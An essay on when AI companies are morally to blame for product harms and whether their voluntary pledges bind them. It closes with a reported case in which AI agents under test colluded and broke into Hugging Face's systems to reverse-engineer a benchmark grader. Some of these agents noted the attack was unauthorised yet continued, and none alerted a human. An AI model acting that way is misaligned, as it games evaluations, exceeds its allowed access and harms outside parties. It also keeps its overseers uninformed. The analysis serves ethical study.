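# The moral responsibility of AI companies for their products, and whether their voluntary commitments bind them

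## What it means to hold an AI company responsible

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are large computer programs that learn from data how to produce text, images or computer code. These models increasingly carry out whole tasks without a person approving each step. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and some of that use harms the users or other people. The companies have made public pledges about safety that no law required, and have since rewritten some of those pledges.

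One moral question is when an AI company is to blame for harm that its product does. Another is whether a public pledge with no legal force places the company under an obligation that still holds when its leaders change or competitors put pressure on it. Philosophers worked on parts of both questions long before AI companies existed, mostly using everyday examples.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

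Suppose a new car's brakes fail and the car hits a cyclist. Someone who asks who is responsible may mean any of four things.

In one sense, being responsible for something means causing it. The brakes were responsible for the crash in the way that a storm is responsible for a flood, though nobody blames the storm (the example is from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). The maker of the car, the garage that last serviced it and the steepness of the hill may all be causes too.

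Blameworthiness, by contrast, means deserving moral criticism for a wrong. If the manufacturer's engineers saw the brakes fail in tests and its managers sold the car anyway, they deserve blame. If no test available at the time would have found the flaw, the company helped to cause the injury but is not to blame for it.

Liability, a legal duty to pay or repair, can fall on the company in both versions of the story. Under EU product law, an injured person has to show only a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and does not have to show carelessness, as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) justifies this by saying that only liability without fault shares the risks of modern production fairly. That directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product,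 and its rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Politicians still disagree about whether the EU should go further. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, with one of them comparing AI to a phone charger that explodes. A centre-right member answered that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. They were arguing about who should pay, which a parliament can settle by a vote, but a vote can't settle whether a company did wrong.

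The last of the four is a forward-looking duty to prevent harm or put it right. Before the sale, the car maker ought to test the brakes; after the first crash, it ought to warn drivers, recall the cars and help the cyclist. A company has this duty even when it is not to blame. If it sold bad brakes without knowing it, it must still recall them once it learns of the fault, and if it keeps quiet instead, it is to blame for the second crash though not for the first. The computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), thinks software developers neglect this duty. He describes a programmer who was asked to make an X-ray device move along a pole to whatever height a technician set. The programmer solved that problem but never considered that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one. Gotterbarn argues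 that engineers who think of responsibility only as blame after the event learn to look for excuses.

A person who causes harm may have a duty to explain it even if they don't deserve blame. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, calls this duty answerability in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). If a driver hits a parked car, the car's owner should not blame her straight away, because she may have swerved to avoid a child. But the owner can expect an explanation, and can fault her if she leaves without giving one. In ordinary morality, Duff argues, people must answer even for harm they caused purely by accident, and it is up to them to provide the excuse. In criminal courts, the prosecution must mostly prove both the act and the guilty mind before the defendant has to answer. If the moral rule carries over to companies, an AI company whose product has plainly contributed to a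 death must explain what it knew and did, even before anyone has shown that it was at fault.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The agent must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what the action would or might do. In Duff's example, a guest who breaks a valuable vase is not to blame if a running child knocked her into it, because she lacked control, or if someone had just put it behind the door she was opening, because she lacked knowledge. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, give a longer list: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Causality and freedom mostly spell out control. Moral agency is the difficult addition, because philosophers dispute whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, has it.

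Philosophers disagree about how much someone must know to be morally responsible for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button on a gym wall, starting a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers would blame John for the broken arm only if he believed that exactly that kind of injury might follow. Others require only that he believed someone might get hurt, and many ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen. The choice matters for AI because a developer can almost never predict the particular conversation in which its model will do harm, but it can often predict the kind of harm. Under the last test, which requires the least knowledge, a harm is foreseeable if a careful developer could have expected harm of that kind, even if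 it could not have predicted the specific instance.

Now suppose that John mistook the button for a light switch, having thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread and ignored a sign above the button. Ignorance can be an excuse, but most philosophers hold that John's does not fully excuse him, because he is to blame for it. He was negligent, meaning that he failed to take the care that would have revealed the danger or prevented the harm. Duff argues similarly that a driver whose steering fails cannot help swerving but is to blame if she never had the car checked. Likewise, a manufacturer that missed the brake fault because it skipped its wet-weather tests should have known about it.

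Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy object that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not, we have to look for an earlier careless act that led to it, and keep going back until we find something he did knowing it was wrong. Often there may be no such act, and then he is not to blame at all. Their opponents reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy even though she was not thinking of the allergy. They also reply that if only conscious wrongdoing counted, people could escape blame by taking care not to think. This second reply is especially strong for companies, which can organise themselves to avoid finding things out. Even on Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy's view, a company that identifies a danger, schedules a test for it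 and then knowingly cancels the test to meet a launch date has done something it knew was wrong.

What counts as careless also changes with experience. In 1990 Batya Friedman discussed a programmer who had released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. Hardly anyone had encountered such a program, so it was debatable whether he was negligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case and notes that nobody would accept that excuse today. An AI developer can likewise plead inexperience when its product behaves in a way nobody has seen before, but not when the behaviour recurs.

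### Developer, deployer and user

An AI product usually involves a developer, which builds and trains the model, a deployer, which puts it into a product or service, and a user. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the example of the assistant that Klarna, a payments company, built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, Klarna the deployer and the shopper the user. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In the EU's AI Act, however, "provider" roughly means the developer and "deployer" means the user, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

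Reed and colleagues add a fourth party, the recipient, who is affected by the AI's action without taking part in it, like the cyclist on the hill. They also describe how knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Developers know their models' limits and known failures but not what people will do with them. Users know what they are doing but may never have heard of those limits. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm happens, and are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Holding one party responsible for everything would therefore make it liable for things it didn't know about or control. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

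That division makes it easy for each party to blame another, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. But *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that sharing responsibility need not reduce it for each party. If a developer sells a model for medical advice knowing that it is unsafe for that purpose, and a clinic adopts it without checking, each is fully responsible for its own wrong.

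*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible for addressing AI's risks, and users and the general public as most vulnerable to them. These ratings concern who can and should act, and do not settle who is to blame for harm already done.

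A developer is responsible for many decisions about its model. In training, it chooses the data, the behaviour to reward and the requests the model should refuse. In testing, it decides which dangers to look for, how long to look, and what result would be bad enough to delay the launch. Once it has the test results, it also cannot plead ignorance of the risks they reveal. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. A developer that has read such a figure and releases a model with similar safeguards knows that some people will defeat them.

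At release, the developer chooses who gets the model and in what form. Afterwards, it decides how closely to monitor use, how to respond to signs of trouble, and when to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers often defend early release as a way of learning from real use. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a company that lets the public find its model's faults owes the public strong care after release and quick compensation for the injured, because the public bears the risks of that testing. The paper even proposes moving resources from prevention to this later care, an approach that suits harms money can repair but is poorly suited to deaths.

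Some of these decisions must now have a named owner. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assign four tasks within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that those assigned these tasks must also get the staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. A written record of who was responsible for a danger makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody was.

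### How an AI model differs from a set of brakes

Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until an AI model performs well, and the developer then tests the model to find out what it will do. Engineers who design a brake, by contrast, build it up part by part and can say what each part is for. AI agents, which choose how to pursue a goal the user gives them, are even harder to predict. Reed and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. If he is right, there may be a responsibility gap for some harms, meaning that nobody meets the conditions for blame.

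The EU's legislators took the position that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A similar argument applies to moral responsibility. If a company knows its product will behave in unexpected ways, it can be blamed for selling it without enough care, even if it could not predict the specific behaviour. This does not justify blaming the company for every unexpected behaviour that thorough testing misses.

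A car's brakes do one job, but people use a general-purpose model to draft letters, plan holidays, write code and talk through their troubles. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that arguments about earlier AI systems mostly concerned a well-defined domain, such as medical diagnosis or driving. The business ethicist Kirsten Martin has argued that a company which sells a system into a particular setting, such as a risk score for judges, takes on a duty to understand that setting. Her test is clear for the risk score but hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no particular setting and its developer would have either a duty to understand most of human life or no duty at all. A more workable standard would hold the developer responsible for the uses it advertises and the uses it can see are common.

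Wide use makes a model's failures easier to foresee. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, and people have a hundred million conversations with it a day, it will give such advice about a hundred times a day. Anyone can expect this, even though no one can predict which conversations it will happen in. A warning label does not settle the matter either, at least in EU law, where foreseeable use includes predictable misuse by children and a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

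A car maker has little control over a car after selling it. Many AI developers, by contrast, keep the model on computers they control, give people access over the internet, and can change it for every user at once. Under the EU directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the defence for defects nobody could have discovered now also depends on what could have been discovered during that period. Similarly, a developer is more to blame morally if it learns of a problem after release and does nothing.

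All this changes when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Others can then reuse and modify the model, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains. Nobody can recall it, and people with the technical means can remove its safeguards. Misuse also becomes harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The developer has little or no control when the harm occurs, but it did have control when it published the weights. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven make a comparable point about a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but did decide to drink. A company that publishes weights therefore has to take nearly all its precautions before release.

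### Promises, intentions, predictions and policies

A voluntary commitment is a public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, which it makes without legal compulsion. The phrase covers several kinds of statement. Here are four about the same subject:

- Promise: "We promise the public that outside experts will test each new model before we release it."
- Statement of intention: "We intend to have outside experts test each new model before we release it."
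- Prediction: "Outside experts will probably test each new model before its release."
- Company policy: "Staff must have outside experts test each new model before its release."

A company's statement may be a promise, an intention, a prediction or a policy, and only a promise by itself gives someone else a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises describes the resulting duty as voluntary, owed to particular people rather than everyone, and seemingly created by an act of will. The company cannot release itself from a promise, though the person it made the promise to can. A company may drop an intention for a good reason, provided that it announced the intention sincerely and gives fair warning to people who have made plans around it. A prediction is a claim about the future that a journalist could make as well as the company could, and if it fails, the speaker was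 mistaken or careless with the evidence. A policy is a rule that a company sets for its own staff, who must follow it until the company changes it. The company may do so whenever it likes, unless it has also promised someone to keep the policy.

Real announcements seldom make clear which of the four they are. "We will have outside experts test each new model" could be any of them. A company under pressure has a motive to reinterpret an old promise as a statement of intention, while its critics have reason to treat every blog post as a promise. Asking whom the company was addressing, and what it wanted from them in return, often helps more than studying the verb it used. A further puzzle is how a company, as opposed to a person, can bind itself by a promise at all.

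A company's pledges can affect its moral responsibility in two ways. First, a pledge can create a duty. A developer may have had no obligation to let outsiders test its model, but once it has promised to, keeping them out is wrong. If a problem the testers would have caught then causes harm, the broken promise is part of the case against the company. Second, a pledge can be evidence of what a company knew. A developer that publishes a plan to stop its model from helping people break into computers cannot later claim that it never considered the possibility.

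This is limited evidence, because cautious companies list remote dangers along with likely ones. A mention shows that the company had thought of a risk, not that it thought the risk was large. Treating warnings as evidence also creates a perverse incentive, since lawyers will advise companies to write fewer of them if any warning may later be used to accuse the company. Morally, a company would gain little by taking that advice, because it would be in the same position as John, who threw away the booklet.

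## Whether a company itself can be to blame

Corporate moral agency is the claim that a company itself, and not only its members, can have duties and deserve blame. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces their disagreement to an older one about groups in general. Individualists hold that facts about individual people can, at least in principle, explain everything a group does, while their opponents think those facts would leave something unexplained.

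The law does not settle whether a company itself can be to blame. Companies can own property and sue because legislatures found that useful, and some legislatures have also given legal personality to rivers.

### Decisions that belong to the company

Peter French made the best-known early case for corporate moral agency in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, consisting of rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own and an organisation chart that assigns posts and powers. His example was Gulf Oil deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. The executives who vote to join may have various private reasons. But if the vote follows the company's procedure and fits its established policy, Gulf Oil has joined for a reason of its own, which need not be any executive's.

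The same structure separates a company's acts from its employees' acts. For example, an AI developer's rules might let two named officers jointly approve the release of a model's weights after a safety review. If both sign off, the company has released the weights, but if one of them uploads the same file to a public website without that approval, an employee has leaked it.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, describe in more detail how a company's aims can differ from those of its staff. They imagine a chemicals manufacturer, Acme, that is committed to profit and to protecting the environment, in that order. When its directors vote on a new product, their job is to reason from Acme's commitments, not their own, so a board of keen environmentalists could vote to abandon the environmental goal. The directors may also never hear of a cleaner option, because the subordinates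 who drew up the list of proposals left it out. In an AI company, staff several levels below anyone with the power to choose a slower and safer launch plan could leave it out in the same way.

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit gave three further conditions a group must meet before anyone can properly hold it responsible. It must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, be able to judge the options by that value, and be able to act on its judgement. He thought many companies meet all three. He later argued more briefly, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, which roughly means that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say.

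### A release that most directors oppose

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit use a voting puzzle, the discursive dilemma, to answer sceptics who say a company's "judgement" is only a name for what most of its directors think. In a version for an AI company, the rule is to release a model if and only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards are adequate.

| Director | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
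|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the release, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on the two conditions and then apply the rule, each condition passes by two to one and they release the model, though only A favours releasing it. If they vote on both conditions and on the release, the board contradicts itself, because it finds both conditions met, accepts that meeting both is enough, and still refuses to release the model.

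A better voting rule will not remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining members' votes on two questions and their conjunction can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, treat every question the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A board must give up one of these. It may let the votes on the two conditions decide the release, and so treat the questions differently, or it may take a provisional vote, notice the contradiction and ask the directors to think again.

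The puzzle shows that a company's judgement on a question can be the opposite of what most of its directors think. So an outsider who learns that the company judged its model ready for release cannot conclude that most of the board thought it was ready.

This example does not show that the company has a mind. Anyone who knows the directors' six votes on the two conditions and the rule for combining them can work out the company's answer, so the directors' opinions still determine it. A group could follow the rule without understanding why safety matters.

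The puzzle does not excuse the directors either. B and C each think the release would be wrong, and they can say so or ask for another vote. Someone also chose the voting procedure, and a board worried about severe harm could require a majority for the release itself as well as for each condition. Directors who never considered this may have been negligent.

### The claim that only people act

Manuel Velasquez rejected corporate moral responsibility in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). On his account, moral responsibility for an intended act belongs to whoever originated it by forming the intention or plan and carrying it out through bodily movements under their own direct control. A company has no body and acts only through people who sign, type or speak, so those people are responsible for what it does.

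Björnsson and Hess have an answer, although they were not writing mainly about Velasquez. A human being's actions also depend on events in her brain that she does not direct one by one, but she is still in control as long as her commitments reliably shape those events. They argue that Acme is likewise in control when its commitments reliably shape what its employees do. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because an employee, unlike a brain cell, is a person who could be blamed instead. But this shows only that the employee may be to blame too.

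Velasquez's test is also hard to apply to omissions, which he set aside when he summarised it. Many accusations against AI companies concern something nobody did, such as running a safety test, so there is no bodily movement to trace. An individualist would have to look for the person who should have run the test, but the company may never have given anyone that job.

Another objection is that even if companies can have intentions, this does not make them moral agents. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* gives the example of a chess computer, which we can describe as intending a certain reply to our opening move without thinking it a moral person. Even a robot programmed never to break moral rules would not be governing its own conduct, and the article argues that the same is true of a company with ethics written into its procedures.

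The comparison with a chess program seems unfair to companies in one respect. Unlike the program, a company can notice, through its people, that its rules lead to something cruel, and then change them. Björnsson and Hess similarly write that a company can draw heavily on human thinking and still act from its own commitments. The sceptic can reply that the moral understanding then belongs to the people. The dispute depends on whether understanding that a company gets from its staff counts as the company's own, and I do not think either side has a decisive answer.

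If a company can be a moral agent because its procedures function like beliefs and intentions, a developer might argue that its AI model is one too and should take the blame. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers will see their conclusion as a reason to reject this functional approach. Even if a model were a moral agent, the developer would still have to answer for its own choices in training and releasing it.

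David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), concludes that calling a company morally responsible is meaningless except as metaphor. He regards the company as a legal instrument that states created for public and private purposes, and thinks citizens who dislike how companies behave should mainly demand better laws. The legal scholar John Hasnas grants, for the sake of argument, that companies are fit to be held responsible, but argues that no one should hold them responsible. He thinks doing so achieves nothing useful that we could not achieve without it, and that punishing a company hurts employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

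### Whether blame requires guilt

Amy Sepinwall, a professor at the Wharton School, has a more specific objection. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argues that it makes no sense to blame companies, because blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel guilty and companies have no feelings. Elsewhere she adds that the argument works even if companies are moral agents, because agency and blameworthiness are different things. She still supports punishing companies. We may punish an adult only if they are guilty, but Sepinwall thinks a likely deterrent effect would be enough to justify punishing a company.

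Björnsson and Hess reply that guilt keeps a person's attention on the wrong she has done and moves her to apologise, make amends and change, without calculating whether she will benefit. They then describe a company, Acme, in which something else has the same effects. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and Acme's own investigation suggests that the accusation is true. The board votes to accept responsibility. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage. None of its employees has to feel guilty, and some may carry out the policy while privately thinking it is a mistake.

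Björnsson and Hess answer the cynical view that Acme is protecting its reputation by arguing that a company may compensate victims simply because its settled position is to do so when it is responsible for harm, even at a cost. That position may have begun as public relations, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful. Their argument makes the large assumption that companies can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires. Acme also acted after a public outcry, so its behaviour does not show whether it was following such a position or protecting its reputation. A developer would provide better evidence if it found a serious flaw in its model that nobody outside the company knew about, and told the people affected.

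Even so, blaming Acme may seem different from blaming a person. A victim who shouts at a person who wronged her wants him to feel the force of her anger, and a company seems unable to. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, treats this as a paradox, since companies can do blameworthy things but cannot be proper targets of angry blame. He resolves it by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility. On such a view, Sepinwall can be right that fury at a company is misplaced, and the company can still have done wrong and owe its victims an explanation and repair.

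Companies also want praise, which raises the same difficulty. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom discusses Salesforce, a software company that pledged in 2020 to double the number of Black employees in leadership positions and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. Critics could suspect that it was protecting itself from bad publicity. Rozeboom argues that doing the right thing earns full credit only if it comes from goodwill towards the people affected. He compares Charity, who enjoys helping as others enjoy baking bread, with Carey, who cares about the person in front of her, and concludes that Carey deserves more credit.

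Rozeboom thinks goodwill matters as direct concern for others when deciding what to do, and a company can build that concern into its procedures even though it cannot feel what Carey feels. An AI developer, for example, might hold a launch review in which the reviewers consider who could get hurt and have the power to delay the release. If they considered only how newspapers would report an accident, they might still delay it, but the company would deserve less credit. Rozeboom allows for mixed motives, so the company can also care about profit. He leaves open how many real companies meet his standard.

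### The problem of many hands

The practical case for blaming companies comes from harms that many people contributed to. Suppose an engineer leaves some disturbing conversations in a model's training data. A tester runs the usual tests, which do not cover very long conversations. A manager cuts the testing period by a week, and an executive reads a one-page summary and approves the release. The model later encourages a user to hurt himself. This is an example, within a single company, of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. It differs from a responsibility gap, which arises because a machine acted on its own.

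Sometimes it is hard to assign blame within a company because outsiders don't know who did what, and good records would solve that problem. In harder cases, everything is known and each person's fault still looks small. Pettit discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed. Pettit argues that if we blame only individuals in such cases, the blame we can fairly give them adds up to less than the wrong deserves, and that blaming the company as well makes up the difference. He also warns that if companies were exempt from blame, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that they could do harm together while each stayed nearly blameless.

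One answer is that the amount of harm is a poor guide to the amount of blame, because several lapses can together kill 193 people even if each is small. French and Patricia Werhane had defended the thesis that some corporate responsibility cannot be passed on to individuals even in principle, but Garrett (1989) rejected it.

The ferry case gives individualists some support. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore dismissed the idea. Much of the blame belongs to people who had heard that warning and had the power to change the system. Most of the blame seems to be missing if we look only at the crew that night, because we find just a sleeping assistant bosun and a set of habits. Likewise, in the AI example, someone decided that a one-page summary was enough for the executive, and someone decided which tests were usual.

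That does not remove every deficit. The people who designed a system may have done so carefully, for a smaller company with a weaker product, and it may since have become dangerous through changes that no one person could see. Then either the company is to blame or nobody is. An individualist can say that nobody is, which is not absurd, since some terrible accidents are nobody's fault. But the individualist must still answer Pettit's point about incentives, and can do so only by insisting on a strong personal duty not to build or run an organisation in which nobody is in a position to know of such dangers.

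Defenders of corporate blame also need a duty of this kind. They usually say that a company is blameworthy because its decision structure can respond to moral reasons. Piovarchy points out that some groups seem unable to respond to certain kinds of consideration. For example, a developer might have no channel through which reports of harm to users could reach anyone who decides on releases. The usual account would seem to excuse the developer, even though we would criticise it for lacking that channel. We can blame the company if it once had a channel and closed it, but if it never had one, the blame falls on its founders.

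### Executives, engineers and investors

A company and its members can both be to blame for the same wrong. Stephanie Collins argues in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023) that organisations do wrong in their own right and that their members can also be implicated, in many ways and to different degrees. She treats members as parts of an organisation, much as slices are parts of a pizza. How deeply members are implicated should determine their share of the cost of putting things right.

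In a separate chapter, *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins gives a strict test for who shares in the wrong itself. Members are part-authors of what their organisation does, and they have an excuse only if they use their role to signal that they disavow it. On this test, an engineer who objects to an unsafe launch has an excuse if she writes her objection into the launch review, but not if she only complains to her husband.

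This seems too hard on some people and too easy on others. A junior tester whose right to live in the country depends on her job risks far more by objecting than a senior researcher whom every competitor would hire. A senior researcher who files an objection every month but keeps building the system he objects to is surely not free of blame. How much we blame people should depend partly on what they risk by speaking up and what they go on doing afterwards.

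Executives usually bear the most blame under any of these views, because they set the deadlines, decide what information reaches them, and can stop a release. Sepinwall thinks that people's indignation towards a company should be directed at its senior managers. She would even justify penalties on the company, such as a ban from public contracts, as a way of damaging the managers' project. An engineer often knows more about a particular fault than the executive does but has less power over the launch. The engineer's main duty is to make sure that someone with that power knows about the fault, after which the executive can no longer plead ignorance.

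Investors' blame is harder to judge. *Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Hull, 2023) explains two legal features that limit their role. Shareholders are not personally liable for the company's debts, and they cannot withdraw their money, because it now belongs to the company. A small shareholder who objects to a launch can do little except sell her shares. If the company pays heavy damages, her shares lose value although she did nothing wrong, which is the unfairness that troubles Hasnas. But she accepted the risk of losses in return for a share of the profits, and bearing a loss is not the same as being blamed. An investor who sits on the board and presses for an early release, however, deserves blame for what he himself knew and did.

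### What follows if the sceptics are right

If Velasquez and Rönnegard are right that no company is ever morally to blame, the duties we attribute to an AI company fall on identifiable people. Directors have to choose a sensible rule for releasing models and make sure they hear about dissent. The executive who approves a launch has to find out what the tests covered. Managers have to pass on bad news, and testers have to report what they find. After a harm, the people who control the company's money have to use it to help the victims, since the money is available whether or not the company is a moral agent.

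Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that much of the debate is either ideology or philosophical whimsy, and suggest asking what companies are responsible for before anything goes wrong. Someone who doubts that a company itself can be to blame can ask this too, but would then ask who in the company has those duties. Whoever takes over a post also takes over its duties, so they need not lapse when someone resigns. Whether a company remains the same promisor under new leaders is a further question.

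The sceptical view does make criticism harder for outsiders. A bereaved family can see that a company's product failed, but usually cannot see which manager shortened the tests. If only individuals can be to blame, the people who run the company owe the family an honest account of who decided what. Without one, the family would have to accuse people at random or accuse nobody, and those who withheld the records would benefit from their silence.

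## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This looks like a clear example of a responsibility gap, because a person who did the same thing would deserve blame, but no person did it.

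The case is also simpler than most because OpenAI developed the models, chose the test and ran it on its own systems. There was no separate deployer, and no customer misused the product. If any people are to blame for what the agents did, they probably worked at OpenAI.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets software with a known flaw and must use it to break in and fetch a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

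Many of the tasks were impossible, although nobody had intended that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

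Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using.

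Judging by the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, the agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. METR sorted the agents with an AI tool and did not have time to check the results closely. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they already had.

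The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One agent noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also took over an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

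OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have occurred. It locked away the research model and paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires automatic monitors to read its more capable models' written reasoning for signs of trouble whenever it trains or tests them on tasks that involve using tools. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

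METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, took no payment for the investigation, but its account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made errors they may not have caught. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and when.

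### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow developed it for weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could control and predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot control or predict everything it does.
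3. So they are not to blame for the acts they could not control or predict.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because machines cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for those acts.

Matthias was mostly concerned with the makers and operators. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes each rule and has made a mistake if a rule is wrong, but a neural network learns its rules from data. Matthias argued that makers lose control as they leave more of the work to the learning process. He did not think society would give such machines up, so he expected the gap to remain.

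Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. If its programmers were negligent, they are to blame. But if they were careful and told the army about the risks, the machine made the choice itself, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander who sent the aircraft out isn't to blame either, because the commander did not choose the target. Nor is the aircraft, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and a machine can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

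OpenAI's agents fit this argument easily. No one directed them towards Hugging Face, and they used previously unknown security flaws. They also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the attack would do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". Testing a single agent alone would not have revealed this influence.

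Matthias and Sparrow had little need to argue that the machine itself could not be to blame, but that claim is harder to take for granted now. A person who wrote that an attack was unauthorised, then joined in because everyone else was doing it, would clearly have known better. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, so ethical considerations could affect what the models did. But a model can learn from human writing to label an act unethical without caring whether anyone gets hurt. Those who think blame requires a capacity for guilt or suffering will say the agents lack it, and nothing in the transcripts could prove them wrong. Locking the model away may have been prudent, but Hugging Face would have little reason to consider it justice.

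If the agents are not to blame, the argument depends on its claims about the people who made and ran them, and most of its critics dispute those claims.

### OpenAI's choice to run the test

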